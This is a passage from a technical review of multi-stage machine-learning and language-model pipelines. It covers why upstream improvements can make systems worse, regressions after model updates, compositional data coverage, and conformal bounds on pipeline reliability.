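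To show how approximation error can rise, Wu and colleagues imagine an upstream model that predicts each item's position on a plane and a downstream model that sorts the items into two classes with a straight line. The upstream model's predictions are inaccurate at first, but a line happens to separate the classes fairly well. An improved upstream model predicts positions closer to the true ones, but the boundary between the classes is more curved there, so even the best line does worse.

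The same thing can happen with three items. Suppose the items at positions 1 and 3 are red, the item at position 2 is green, and the downstream model can only use a single cut-off. If the old upstream model wrongly puts the third item at 0, a cut-off between 1 and 2 sorts all three correctly. If the new model puts every item in its true position, no single cut-off can separate the red items from the green one.

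Estimation error can rise even when the downstream model is flexible enough. In Wu and colleagues' second illustration, the downstream model can fit certain curves but has only six labelled examples. With the old predictions, the best curve is simple, and six examples are enough to get close to it. With the more accurate predictions, the best curve is more complicated, and the retrained model does not get close to it. More examples would probably fix this, but they would not help the straight-line model.

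### When two upstream models feed the same component

If a component has two upstream models, part of the upstream error depends on how well those models complement each other. Wu and colleagues call this part the compatibility error. It can rise when an upgrade removes information that only the old model provided.

Suppose two detectors each report whether a scene contains a pedestrian, and a downstream model receives only their answers. Of 100 scenes, 70 contain a pedestrian, 20 a road sign and 10 a dog. One detector mistakes the signs for pedestrians, so it classifies 80 scenes correctly. The other mistakes the dogs for pedestrians, so it classifies 90 correctly. The downstream model gets all 100 right by reporting a pedestrian only when both detectors do.

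Suppose the developers then replace the detector that confuses signs. The new detector confuses only dogs, and its accuracy is 90% rather than 80%, but the downstream model now receives the same two answers for a dog as for a pedestrian. No amount of retraining can make the downstream model right about more than 90 scenes. This is a realistic risk because more accurate language models tend to share more of their errors.

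An upgrade can also remove an error that cancelled another. Suppose one model estimates how long a parcel spends in the warehouse, another estimates its time on the road, and a third adds the two. If both estimates use a departure time that is ten minutes too late, the warehouse estimate is ten minutes too long and the road estimate ten minutes too short, so the total is right. Correcting only the warehouse estimate makes the total ten minutes too short. Retraining could remove a constant error like this, but not one that varies unpredictably from parcel to parcel.

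Ye and Hu (2026), in *From Outcomes to Components*, tested whether correcting part of a repair could make the whole repair worse. Language models proposed the repairs for damaged data, and each repair involved deciding which records to change and how to change them. In a database experiment, correcting only the second decision made 17 of 108 repairs worse. In one case, the model had selected far too many rows but reduced their values by only 7.7%. The right reduction for the damaged rows was 25.4%, but applying it to the whole selection harmed the healthy rows more than the original reduction had. In a traffic experiment, 6 of 114 repairs got worse when Ye and Hu corrected either decision alone, but better when they corrected both. One model made both decisions, with no retraining, so the figures don't indicate how common the problem is in pipelines of separate models.

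### An experiment with car and pedestrian detectors

Wu and colleagues also produced self-defeating improvements in a realistic vision system. The system's first model takes images from two side-by-side cameras and estimates disparity, which is how far each point shifts between the two images. Nearby objects shift more than distant ones, so an ordinary program can turn the disparities into a three-dimensional map. Two detectors then use the map and the images, one to find cars and the other to find pedestrians.

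They trained two versions of the disparity model on KITTI, a public collection of street scenes. The old version minimised errors in distance and the new one minimised errors in disparity. On the component test, which measured disparity, the average error fell from 1.28 to 1.21. They then trained the detectors separately for each version, using two detector designs. The table shows average precision, a measure from 0 to 100 that rewards finding the objects without raising false alarms:

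| Detector | Old disparity model | New disparity model | Perfect disparities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |

Three of the four scores fell with the new model, and the fourth hardly changed. When Wu and colleagues scored the objects' positions as seen from above, all four scores fell, by 1 to 7 points. The drops for cars were only about one point, so chance differences between training runs may explain some of them.

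For cars, the likely cause is upstream error. The new model had a lower average error than the old one within 20 metres (1.21 against 1.32) but a higher one beyond that (1.20 against about 1.1), and most cars in the data were relatively far away. Whether the new model counted as better also depended on the component test. A test of distance errors might well have favoured the old model, which had been trained on those errors.

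The pedestrian test covered only people within 20 metres, so the new model should have helped. But the detectors had been trained on pedestrians at all distances, and Wu and colleagues suspect that the noisier shapes of distant people made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When they trained the detectors only on pedestrians within 20 metres, the score with the new disparity model rose from 30.53 to 34.20 for Point-RCNN and from 44.10 to 46.14 for Frustum PointNet. With this change in training, the upgrade improved Frustum PointNet's score, but Point-RCNN only returned to about its original 34.42.

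### Upgrades in language-model pipelines

Developers who rent a language model often have to upgrade because providers retire old models. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) puts the cycle at roughly 12 months. Developers can replace only the model and keep the rest of the pipeline, including the prompts. Most of the recent evidence comes from such replacements. It shows what can go wrong when the rest of the pipeline isn't adapted to the new model, but not how much would still go wrong after retraining or new prompts.

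Some failures are simple. In *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of open-source applications, 41% of the code changes identified as model replacements mentioned that something had broken. Often the old model had stopped responding, or the new one rejected a setting. One application hid the resulting error, and its dog breed identifier answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

A replacement that works properly can still do worse on particular cases. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) gave 900 questions to three successive OpenAI models, 50 times each. They counted a model as reliably worse on a question if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was unlikely to be due to chance. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, average scores rose by 2.3 points in graduate-level knowledge, 7.3 in mathematics and 1.9 in following instructions. Yet GPT-5.5 was reliably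 worse on 5.0%, 6.0% and 8.3% of the questions in these subjects. Xu and Wu chose tests that were neither too easy nor too hard for the models, so the rates may be lower in ordinary use.

Some regressions matter only to the next component. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the score for following instructions fell by 3.9 points under strict marking but by only 0.04 points when the marking tolerated small differences in format. A human reader might not notice those differences, but they could stop a program that expects an exact format.

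A pipeline may also rely on model behavior that the prompt doesn't specify. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) examined updates to GPT-4o and Llama 3 and found that 22.9% of the results got worse. Large drops were almost twice as common for requirements that the prompt didn't mention. After one minor update, for example, GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce skimmable text.

The same upgrade can help one pipeline and harm another. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had language models grade search results. When they replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini on one set of results, exact agreement with human graders fell from 55.8% to 35.6% with a direct prompt, but rose from 39.0% to 45.1% with a prompt that split the grading into separate questions. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), which covers essay scoring, two of five model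 updates raised agreement with human markers, two lowered it, and the fifth had an unclear effect.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) reports a more complete failure in models that score research proposals so that a pipeline can select the best. When Mistral Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1, it gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, and 59% of the selection changed. The new model still wrote specific comments on each proposal, and in a separate test its lists of defects distinguished sound proposals from flawed ones better than the old model's did. A developer who read only the comments might have approved the upgrade, but no downstream model could rank proposals from identical scores. Rewording the prompt restored part of the spread in scores.

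### How often upgrades help

Upstream improvements often do help downstream. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, perfect disparities raised every score in the table by at least 19 points. In the Vietnamese speech pipeline, the better recogniser also led to better translations. In *WorldGuide* (2026), a system that generates instructional videos, task success rose by 5.49% when correct plans replaced the learned planner's and the video model stayed the same.

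Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, tested many more replacements. Their agent had four modules, for planning, reasoning, acting and reflecting, and a small Llama model ran all four at first. They substituted nine other models in every combination of modules, on seven kinds of task. Replacing all four modules improved the results in 55 of 63 cases. The average effect of replacing a given module was negative in 62 of 252 cases, though usually small. Not every substitute was a stronger model. A much larger Llama model raised accuracy in mathematics from 18.0% to 57.2%, but cut success in ordering airline tickets from 19.9% to 1.6%. That drop was mainly due to its effect in the acting module.

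An upgrade can also make no difference. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a system that answers medical questions for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. A better search model raised the share of retrieved passages that were relevant from 27.0% to 39.6%, but the answers contained no more of the key facts, possibly because a passage can be on the right topic without containing the fact needed for the answer.

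Improving one component usually improves the whole system, and this tendency is strong enough to help in choosing models. In *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2025) chose a model for each stage largely by how well it did that stage's job. The resulting systems were 5% to 70% more accurate than systems that used one model throughout. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a better stage does not always make a better system. In one test, a simpler search that changed one model at a time got stuck on a poor combination. This can happen when two stages are weak, because improving either one makes little difference until the other improves too.

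### What to test before releasing an upgrade

Developers should test the current pipeline and the upgraded one on the same realistic inputs, running the upgraded one both with and without retraining the downstream models. If the upgraded pipeline does worse than the current one only without retraining, they can release the new upstream model together with the retrained downstream models. If it does worse even with retraining, the improvement is self-defeating. More downstream data may then reduce estimation error, and a more flexible downstream model may reduce approximation error. If neither helps, the new upstream model's output probably lacks information that the old one's contained. Developers can then keep the old model or pass both models' outputs downstream.

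The test has to cover every component that receives the new output, because some may improve while others get worse. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) likewise advises retesting the receiving component after a repair.

Developers also need to count the cases that improve separately from those that get worse. Suppose that out of 1,000 cases, 70 change from wrong to right and 50 from right to wrong. The net gain is 20 cases, or two percentage points, but its standard error is about √(70 + 50), or 11 cases, so the gain could be due to chance. The 50 new failures may also be more serious than the 70 old ones. If the model's answers to the same case vary, each case needs several runs. Xu and Wu found 457 reliable changes across their comparisons, and could not have established any of them from a single answer per model.

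Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, found no dependable way to predict which cases will get worse when a language model is updated. The new model's confidence was the most useful sign for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. For harder mathematics and programming, comparing the probabilities that the old and new versions gave to an answer more often added useful information.

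Teams can limit retesting to a fixed set of important cases and past failures. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning this set whenever the model version, the prompt or the way the system ranks documents changes. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) adds that developers should specify the output format in advance, because an update is more likely to break the format than the reasoning, and software can detect format errors more easily.

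Zhang and Yang propose checking a new scoring model with about 200 calls. The check tests whether the scores still vary, whether the ranking has changed by more than it does between two runs of the same model, and whether the average has moved. If the scores no longer vary, the team should not use the new model. If the ranking has changed, the team should rescore the old items. If only the average has moved, the team can adjust the scale.

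Some bad upgrades will still get through screening. In an experiment described in *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), screening caught 18 of 24 faulty upgrades and accepted all 18 sound ones. The system also ran new versions alongside the old ones before relying on them, monitored them after release, and could return to the old version. With a rented model, returning to the old version is impossible once the provider retires it.

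## How do data coverage and model capacity limit what a chain can handle?

A team can test only a small part of what its pipeline may have to do. Suppose a speech translation company runs four stages: a recogniser, a model that restores punctuation, a translator and a speech generator. It keeps ten variants of each for different accents, subjects and customers, and any variant can follow any variant of the previous stage. That makes 40 variants, 300 adjacent pairs (100 at each of the three interfaces) and 10,000 complete pipelines. Adding one variant to each stage would raise these totals to 44, 363 and 14,641.

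Data coverage is how much of the range of possible inputs and component combinations the training or test data contain. In a pipeline with four stages and ten variants of each, ten well-chosen pipelines can cover all 40 variants, and 100 can cover all 300 pairs of adjacent variants, but those 100 are only 1% of the 10,000 possible pipelines.

### When covering the parts is enough

Testing the 40 variants is enough if two conditions hold:

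- Each component gives an acceptable output for everything its upstream neighbours can send.
- Each interface carries everything that matters to the later stages.

The recogniser then sends the punctuation model an input it can handle, the punctuation model does the same for the translator, and so on, whichever variants are in use. If each component instead fails on up to 1% of the inputs that any upstream chain sends it, then by the serial law the whole chain fails on at most 4% of its inputs.

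A company with two recognisers and two translators shows what can happen without the first condition. Recogniser A writes numbers as words and recogniser B writes them as digits. Translator C handles both, but translator D handles only words. The company tests A with D and B with C, and both pipelines work. B with D fails even though all four models have passed a test.

Suppose both translators can handle any text, but the interface leaves something out. A British recogniser transcribes "the third of April" as "3/4", and an American one transcribes "March fourth" the same way. A translator that reads the day first gets the British date right and the American one wrong. As with the sentence about the niece called Lucy, more training on transcripts can't fix this.

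Checking the first condition can itself take 300 tests, since each component has to handle the outputs of all ten upstream variants. An agreed format can bring the number back down to 40, though no format can prevent misheard words. For example, if every recogniser must write dates in full, engineers can check each recogniser against that rule and each translator against everything the rule allows.

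Testing all the adjacent pairs may not be enough either. If the punctuation model leaves digits unchanged, recogniser B's digits reach translator D. The three components then fail together, even though B works with the punctuation model and the punctuation model works with D when recogniser A comes first.

Shin and colleagues produced a failure of the second kind in an experiment. A small network found the longest run of one repeated symbol in a string, and a fixed rule combined the answers for two strings by keeping the longer run. The strings 01111 and 11110 both give the answer "four 1s". If 11200 is added to the end of each, the longest run is six in the first case and four in the second. The rule receives the same answers in both cases, so it always reports four. To be correct in both, it would also need the runs at the ends of the strings.

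The network trained on labels made this way had high overall accuracy, but its accuracy was close to zero on strings where the run across the join was three symbols longer than any run in either half. Removing the wrong labels didn't help, because the remaining examples contained no such runs.

### How many combinations have to be in the data

If the variants behave in a regular way, a few random combinations can be enough to learn from. Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, consider tasks with T steps and D possible operations at each step, which makes D^T tasks. They prove that a learner can handle nearly any of these tasks after training on a random sample of

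n = D × ln(100 × D × T)

tasks. For ten operations and four steps, n is about 83 out of 10,000.

The formula comes from limiting the risk of missing an operation. A random task leaves out a given operation at a given step with probability 1 − 1/D, so n random tasks all leave it out with probability at most e^(−n/D). There are D × T operations, so the probability of missing at least one is at most D × T × e^(−n/D). This bound equals 1% at the formula's value of n. The same calculation for the 300 adjacent pairs gives about 1,030 random pipelines.

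The theorem assumes that the learner sees the result of every step, has unlimited examples of each training task and gets some demonstrations of the new task. It also assumes that the training tasks are chosen at random. Abedsoltan and colleagues found that training on a badly chosen set can fail even if the set contains nearly all the tasks. In the company's case, 9,000 of the 10,000 pipelines don't use a given translator, so testing all 9,000 would reveal nothing about that translator.

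Covering every variant may also not be enough if the variants fall into separate groups. Suppose the company has a British and an American product line, each with five variants per stage, and never mixes them. It could test all 1,250 pipelines in the two lines, which include all 40 variants, without discovering the problem with "3/4". Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, prove that several rules can fit data with this kind of gap but disagree about the mixed cases. In their experiments, networks also did worse on new combinations when a few modules were rare in the training data, but not when a few were very common.

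### Networks trained on combinations

Most recent experiments on coverage use a single network that learns to carry out several operations in a row. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences of string operations, such as sorting the letters or keeping only the vowels. Direct models learned only from the final string, while step-by-step models also learned to write out every intermediate string.

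In one set of tasks, each operation replaced every letter with another according to a random table. The direct models got none of the unseen sequences right, even those with only two operations. The step-by-step models got nearly all of them right when the test and training sequences had the same length.

With more varied operations, the direct models appeared to do much better, mainly because many of the new test sequences were equivalent to sequences in the training data. For example, finding the most frequent letter and then sorting gives the same result as sorting first. The direct models scored 4% when no test sequence had an equivalent in the training data and 70% when all of them did.

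In these figures, two sequences count as equivalent if their outputs match on as little as 1% of inputs. When Pruthi and colleagues required a match on 95%, the supposedly new sequences scored 84%, because the training data still contained many near-equivalents.

They also measured how far the test data departed from the training data in two respects: how often each operation appeared at each position, and how often it directly followed each other operation. For both they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

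the sum of p × ln(p / q)

where p is an operation's (or pair's) share of the test data and q its share of the training data. Suppose two operations each fill the first position half the time in training. If one of them fills it 90% of the time in testing, the divergence is 0.37. If that operation filled it only 10% of the time in training, the divergence is 1.76. It is infinite if the operation never appeared there in training.

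Accuracy fell steadily for both direct and step-by-step models as the divergence by position grew. Divergence by pair did little harm in the letter-replacement tasks unless it was extreme, but it did more harm with the varied operations.

Position also matters when language models combine facts. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which a model could use a fact as the second step of an unseen combination only if it had seen that fact as a second step in training.

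Shin and colleagues found that a language model handled commands less reliably in sequences when it had learned them only individually. They taught the model 119 text-processing commands one at a time, then trained it on sequences that left out 30 of the commands. On new sequences of two to six commands, it succeeded 88% of the time when all the commands had appeared in training sequences, 73% when one had not, and 46% when none had.

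These results don't transfer directly to separately trained models. A pipeline passes on intermediate results, so it can't fail in the way the direct models did, by never learning the steps. Shin and colleagues' language model had to write the whole sequence at once. If it had written each command separately and ordinary software had joined them, it would not have needed to see the combinations. (They used this method to make the training labels.)

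Two lessons do carry over to pipelines. Developers can use the divergence measures to compare the combinations in their tests with those in actual use. They should also count combinations as different only if they produce different outputs. For example, if all ten punctuation models leave a test's transcripts unchanged because the punctuation is already correct, testing all ten adds almost nothing to testing one.

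### Chains of image models

An earlier experiment came closer to a chain of separate models. In *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers on clean images and on images with one of six kinds of damage, such as blur, noise or rotation, then tested them on 160 combinations of two to six kinds. One approach used a single network for all the kinds of damage. Another used separate modules inside the network, each trained to undo one kind, and applied the relevant modules in sequence.

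The modular networks were more accurate on nearly every group of combinations in the three image collections. Single networks did fairly well with two or three kinds of damage but rarely did better than chance with five or six. However, the modular networks' results varied a lot between training runs, mainly because the modules ended up in different parts of the network. Mason and colleagues ran each experiment three times and chose one run as the main example, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The modules also learned partly from the classifier's errors, so they were not trained fully separately.

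They also trained a separate model for each kind of damage to turn damaged images into clean ones, then ran the relevant models in sequence and passed the result to a classifier. This chain did relatively poorly with two or three kinds of damage, partly because the order of the models mattered, but with more kinds it often beat all the other methods. Each model had learned from images with a single kind of damage, but in the chain it received images with several kinds, or images that another model had already altered.

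Later work on photo restoration found the same problem. *RestoreAgent* (2024) found that one restoration model can alter the remaining damage so much that the next model no longer works, and noted that four kinds of damage can be removed in 24 orders. *DiTTo* (Choi and Oh, 2026) gives the example of a dark, noisy photo, where brightening first can amplify the noise. *An Intelligent Agentic System for Complex Image Restoration Problems* (2024) found in trials that removing the noise first works slightly better, while the order hardly matters for noise and compression marks. According to *Q-Agent* (2025), undoing the damage in the exact reverse of the order in which it occurred is not always best.

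These systems mostly look for a good order for existing models. *Compression as an Action* (2026) uses a fixed list of priorities. Other systems try every remaining model at each step and keep the best result. For five kinds of damage, this takes 15 trials, compared with 120 possible orders. Choi and Oh instead trained a model to predict the best next step, using a low-compute simulation of the restoration models. A better order avoids some of the inputs that a model can't handle, but it doesn't make the model able to handle them.

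### Can one model fit both clean and imperfect inputs?

A model's capacity is the range of functions it can represent. If a downstream model has too little capacity, training it on flawed inputs may make it worse on clean ones, which is a form of the approximation error described earlier.

Suppose a car should brake for any pedestrian within 20 metres. One distance estimator is exact and another reads 10% too high, so when the reading is 21 metres, the pedestrian is 21 metres away if it came from the exact estimator but about 19 if it came from the other. A braking model that receives only the reading can't distinguish these cases, whatever its capacity. If its input also identifies the estimator, it can be right every time, but only if it has enough capacity to represent two cut-offs, 20 metres for the exact estimator and 22 for the other.

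Developers can check whether a downstream model has too little capacity by training three versions: one on clean inputs, one on imperfect inputs and one on both. If the version trained on both does as well as each of the others on the kind of input that the other was trained on, capacity is not the problem. In the Vietnamese speech experiment, the translator trained on both kinds of text met this standard on correct transcripts but fell slightly short on the recognisers' transcripts. Limited capacity or the mix of training examples could explain the gap, and repeating the comparison with a larger translator would help show which.

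Giving a downstream model the original input as well as the upstream output can restore lost information, but the model may then need more data. In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) trained language models on artificial two-step tasks. The first step combined two symbols into an intermediate result, and the second combined that result with a third symbol. With 50 possible symbols, a model learned to handle unseen combinations after about 20,000 examples. When the second step also depended directly on one of the original two symbols, the model still failed after training on 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 possible examples. Increasing its size to 1.5 billion parameters made no significant difference.

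According to Chang and colleagues, the model normally learns to treat two inputs alike if they lead to the same intermediate result. It can't do this when one of the original symbols also matters later, so it has to learn each case separately. A translator that receives both a transcript and a recording might face a milder version of this problem, because real speech is much more regular than the random tables used in the study's tasks.

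### Does a larger model extend coverage?

A larger model may handle combinations missing from its training data, or it may only do better on what the data already covered. Research from 2025 and 2026 supports both possibilities, depending on the task.

Redhardt and colleagues found that larger networks did better on unseen combinations of modules, given enough training data. With 16 modules and three in each task, their networks scored between 0.95 and 1.00 on unseen combinations, where 1 is perfect. The number of training tasks the networks needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. Redhardt and colleagues also proved that a network can represent all the combinations with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules. They did not prove that training will find such a network. No network could learn a module that was missing from the data.

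In Chang and colleagues' ordinary two-step tasks, the data needed grew as a power of the number of symbols, with a measured exponent of 2.26. For three steps the exponent was 2.58, so doubling the symbols required about six times as much data. These exponents stayed the same when the models grew from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters. When the model also learned to write out the intermediate results, the exponent for three steps fell to 1.76, and doubling the symbols required only 3.4 times as much data. On inputs with a step that the training data didn't cover, accuracy stayed at chance however long training continued.

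The results probably differ because the tasks do. Redhardt and colleagues' modules combine according to a regular rule, which a larger network can represent more accurately, but Chang and colleagues' random tables have no such rule, so a model can't work out an entry that the data doesn't reveal. Most real tasks lie between these extremes.

More data of the same kind does little to make up for a lack of variety. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained image models to recognise pairs of properties, such as colour and shape. With four times as many images of the same pairs, accuracy was still 60 to 80% lower on unseen pairs than on familiar ones. In most of their datasets, accuracy on unseen pairs passed 90% only when training included at least three quarters of all possible pairs. These figures are optimistic because Uselis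 and colleagues chose the best version of each model by its score on the test data. Models already trained on large image datasets did better, but they also improved when training included more of the pairs.

The number of combinations in the training data matters as well as the proportion. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), a simulated robot learned to follow commands made of a verb, an adjective and a noun, and always trained on a third of the possible commands. It succeeded on 85.1% of the unseen commands when it trained on 60 of 180, but on only 29% when it trained on 16 of 48. The larger training set gave it many more examples of how words combine.

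There is little evidence on whether these patterns hold in chains of separately trained models. Nearly all the figures come from single networks that learned whole combinations, as an end-to-end system must.

Shin and colleagues provide the closest evidence. They had language models of different sizes answer questions one fact at a time. A model with 2 billion parameters got 45% of the final answers right, and one with 9 billion got 65%. But the same model handled every step, and the experiment did not separate better coverage from better accuracy on familiar questions.

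Developers who buy a larger ready-made model also may not know whether any improvement comes from its size or from broader training data, because the seller often doesn't publish that data. They can still measure the improvement by running the old and new models on the variants and pairs that are rare in their own records, where a gap in coverage is most likely.

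## Can the reliability of the whole be bounded from tests of the parts?

The serial law already sets an upper limit on a pipeline's failure rate. A chain's failure rate is at most the sum of its components' failure rates, as long as developers measure those rates on the right inputs. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a paper on safeguards for language-model agents, points out that single-component rates alone cannot support a tighter limit. A tighter limit requires more information, such as how large the errors are, how the components behave in a simulation, or which faults must occur together to cause a failure.

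### How many cases a direct test needs

Developers can instead test the whole pipeline. If it fails on a share ε of cases, the probability of seeing no failures in n random cases is (1 − ε)^n. Developers who see no failures can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is at most about 3/n, because a higher rate would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

Certifying a failure rate of at most 1% takes 299 cases without a failure, and certifying a rate of at most one in a million takes about three million. If one case fails, the number of cases needed to certify a rate of at most ε rises from about 3/ε to about 4.7/ε.

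Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) explain in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* why an end-to-end test needs so many cases. Suppose the test has to distinguish a system that fails at rate ε from one that fails twice as often. Even the worse system fails only once in 1/(2ε) cases on average, so a test with far fewer cases than that would probably produce no failures from either system.

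Most teams can afford to test a speech translator end to end on a few hundred cases, but not on millions. Each case needs a known correct final answer, and every new version of a component requires a new test. End-to-end data may not exist if the components come from different suppliers or if privacy rules prevent their data from being combined.

### Adding up two error margins

Gong and colleagues developed a method for teams that have test data for each of two models but none for the whole system. It works only if the final output is a number. In their main experiment, the upstream model estimates the depth of every point in an indoor photo. The downstream model uses the depth maps of two photos to estimate how much their views overlap.

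The method builds on conformal prediction, a standard way to put an error margin around a model's predictions. Developers run the model on, say, 99 held-out cases with known answers and use the 90th smallest error as the margin. If a new case comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any rank among the 100 errors, so it has at least a 90% chance of falling within the margin, whatever the distribution of the errors.

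Without correct final answers for the original photos, developers can't calculate the system's errors. But they can measure two parts of them:

- The carried error is the change in the final output when the downstream model receives the upstream model's depth maps instead of the correct ones. Measuring it takes photos with correct depth maps, but no correct overlaps.
- The downstream error is the gap between the final output and the right answer when the downstream model receives correct depth maps. Measuring it takes depth maps with correct overlaps, but no photos.

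The system's error can't exceed the sum of the two. The reasoning is the same as in the earlier recursion for errors of degree, except that developers measure the carried error directly instead of multiplying the upstream error by a worst-case factor L.

They then divide the permitted failure rate between the two parts. With a 90% target, they can allow each part to exceed its margin in 5% of cases. The system's error will exceed the sum of the margins in at most 10% of cases, regardless of how the two errors are related.

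An unequal division sometimes gives a narrower result. Suppose a margin of 4 covers the carried error in 95% of cases and a margin of 2 covers the downstream error in 95%, for a total of 6. If a margin of 3 covers the carried error in 91% of cases and a margin of 2.5 covers the downstream error in 99%, the total is 5.5 and still holds in at least 90% of cases. Gong and colleagues use whichever division gives the smallest total. (For a strict guarantee, developers would have to fix the division before looking at the errors.)

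They calculated the margins from 500 cases and checked them on 5,000 others. With a 90% target, these were the results:

| Data behind the margin | Correct answers inside it | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Downstream model only, weighted to match its real inputs | 27.5% | 0.33 |
| Downstream model only, adaptive method | 19.6% | 0.30 |
| Whole system | 90.9% | 1.14 |
| Both models separately | 99.6% | 1.50 |
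| Both models separately, in clusters | 90.8% | 1.22 |

The margins based only on the downstream model failed badly, even when Gong and colleagues corrected for the change in its inputs. That correction does not account for the errors that come from the depth maps.

The margins based on both models were safe but too wide. Like the earlier limits for errors of degree, they don't account for errors that cancel. The excess was larger at lower targets. In a simulated system with a 50% target, the intervals covered 85.8% of the answers and were more than twice as wide as those from end-to-end data.

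To narrow the intervals, Gong and colleagues grouped test cases with similar depth maps into clusters and calculated separate margins for each cluster. The observed result looks excellent, but it is not guaranteed, because they aimed for about ten cases per cluster, which is too few. No matter how developers divide a permitted failure rate of 10% between the two margins, at least one margin has to hold in 95% of cases or more, and conformal prediction needs at least 19 cases to guarantee that. Gong and colleagues also found that coverage fell below the target when there were too many clusters.

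A system can have good coverage and still not be useful. An overlap ratio normally lies between 0 and 1, so even the intervals from end-to-end data were wider than the range of possible values.

### Why the method needs correct intermediate values

Both parts of the error depend on the correct depth map, so the method needs one. The method suits speech translation in one respect, since it doesn't need recordings with translations, which are scarce. But it can't be used when one model passes another a list of learned numbers with no agreed meaning, because nobody can supply the correct list.

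The correct intermediate values in the downstream test also have to resemble those in actual use. Translations of news articles would give the wrong margin for a system that translates telephone calls. And developers would need a numerical distance between translations. They could count the word changes needed to turn one into the other, since such counts also obey the rule that the total can't exceed the sum. But two good German translations of a sentence may differ in half their words, so the margin would mean little.

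### Methods that use fully labelled cases

Two newer methods require the correct intermediate value and the correct final answer for the same cases. Zhang, Amin and Perakis (2025), in *Decomposition-Based Modular Conformal Prediction for Two-Stage Modeling*, split the error much as Gong and colleagues do. They define the upstream part of the error as the change in the size of the final error when the upstream model's output replaces the correct intermediate value.

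In a simple simulated system with a 90% coverage target, the clustered version of Gong and colleagues' method covered 98.9% of answers, with intervals 3.16 wide. One version of the new method covered 94.9% with a width of 2.39, and end-to-end calibration covered 89.7% with a width of 1.99. A team with fully labelled cases can always calibrate end to end, so the split needs some other benefit to justify its wider intervals.

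One benefit of Gong and colleagues' wider intervals is some protection when conditions change. When Zhang and colleagues gradually made the upstream relationship noisier, end-to-end calibration covered only 72.8% of answers, their own method covered 84.2%, and Gong and colleagues' method covered 92.3%. Zhang and colleagues dismiss this as a side effect of intervals that are too wide everywhere. That is fair if the aim is an accurate margin, but a developer who only needs a safe limit might still prefer the method that stayed above 90%.

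*PASC* (Kotte, 2026) covers chains of any length in which every stage has to be right. Developers give each stage's output an error score and record only the worst score in each case. They find the limit that this worst score stays below in 90% of cases. All the stages are within the limit exactly when the worst one is, so the limit holds for the whole chain without any assumption about dependence between stages. Calibrating each stage separately at 90% does not guarantee 90% for the whole chain. With three independent stages, all three would be within their limits only 73% of the time.

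Kotte tried this on a pipeline that finds names in news text, links them to database entries and assigns them a type. With a 90% target, the new method reached 96.4%, dividing the permitted failure rate equally among the stages reached 93.4%, and calibrating each stage separately reached 86.5%.

These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. Kotte's scores for this experiment depend on each model's confidence in its own top answer, not in the correct answer. The percentages therefore show how often confidence stayed within the usual range, which can happen even when a model is wrong. With an 80% target, the method reached only 76.6%. Calibrating on the worst stage is sound, but the scores should be based on the correct answers.

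### Carrying the worst case through the chain

Engineers often have a simulation of every component and measurements of each real component by itself, but have never measured the assembled system. They can run the complete simulation as often as they like, but its components may be inaccurate and its inputs may differ from those in actual use. *Validation of Composite Systems by Discrepancy Propagation* (Reeb, Patel and colleagues, 2022) shows how to calculate from this evidence how much worse the real system could be than the simulation.

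Their method relies on a distance D between two distributions, which is zero when they are identical. It has four steps:

1. Run the simulation and record what passes between the components.
2. Estimate the distance between the simulated inputs and a sample of real ones.
3. For the first component, consider every mix of real inputs within that distance of the simulated mix. Find the one that makes the component's real outputs differ most from the simulated outputs. The resulting distance becomes the limit on the next component's inputs. Repeat until the end of the chain.
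4. Among all the final outputs within the last limit, find the mix with the most failures. Its failure rate is the bound for the whole system.

If q is the simulated distribution, p a possible real one and B_in the limit on the distance between their inputs, step 3 calculates

B_out = the maximum of D(p_out, q_out) over all p with D(p_in, q_in) ≤ B_in

The recogniser and translator serve as an example here, with distance measured as the difference in percentage points. Suppose the simulation contains 80% quiet recordings and 20% noisy ones, and the real shares may differ by up to 10 points. As before, the recogniser produces hard transcripts from 2% of quiet recordings and 32% of noisy ones, so 8% of the simulated transcripts are hard. In the worst permitted case, 30% of recordings are noisy and 11% of transcripts are hard, so the limit for the next step is 3 points. If the translator fails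 on 1% of easy transcripts and 40% of hard ones, the simulated failure rate is 4.1% and the bound is 5.3%.

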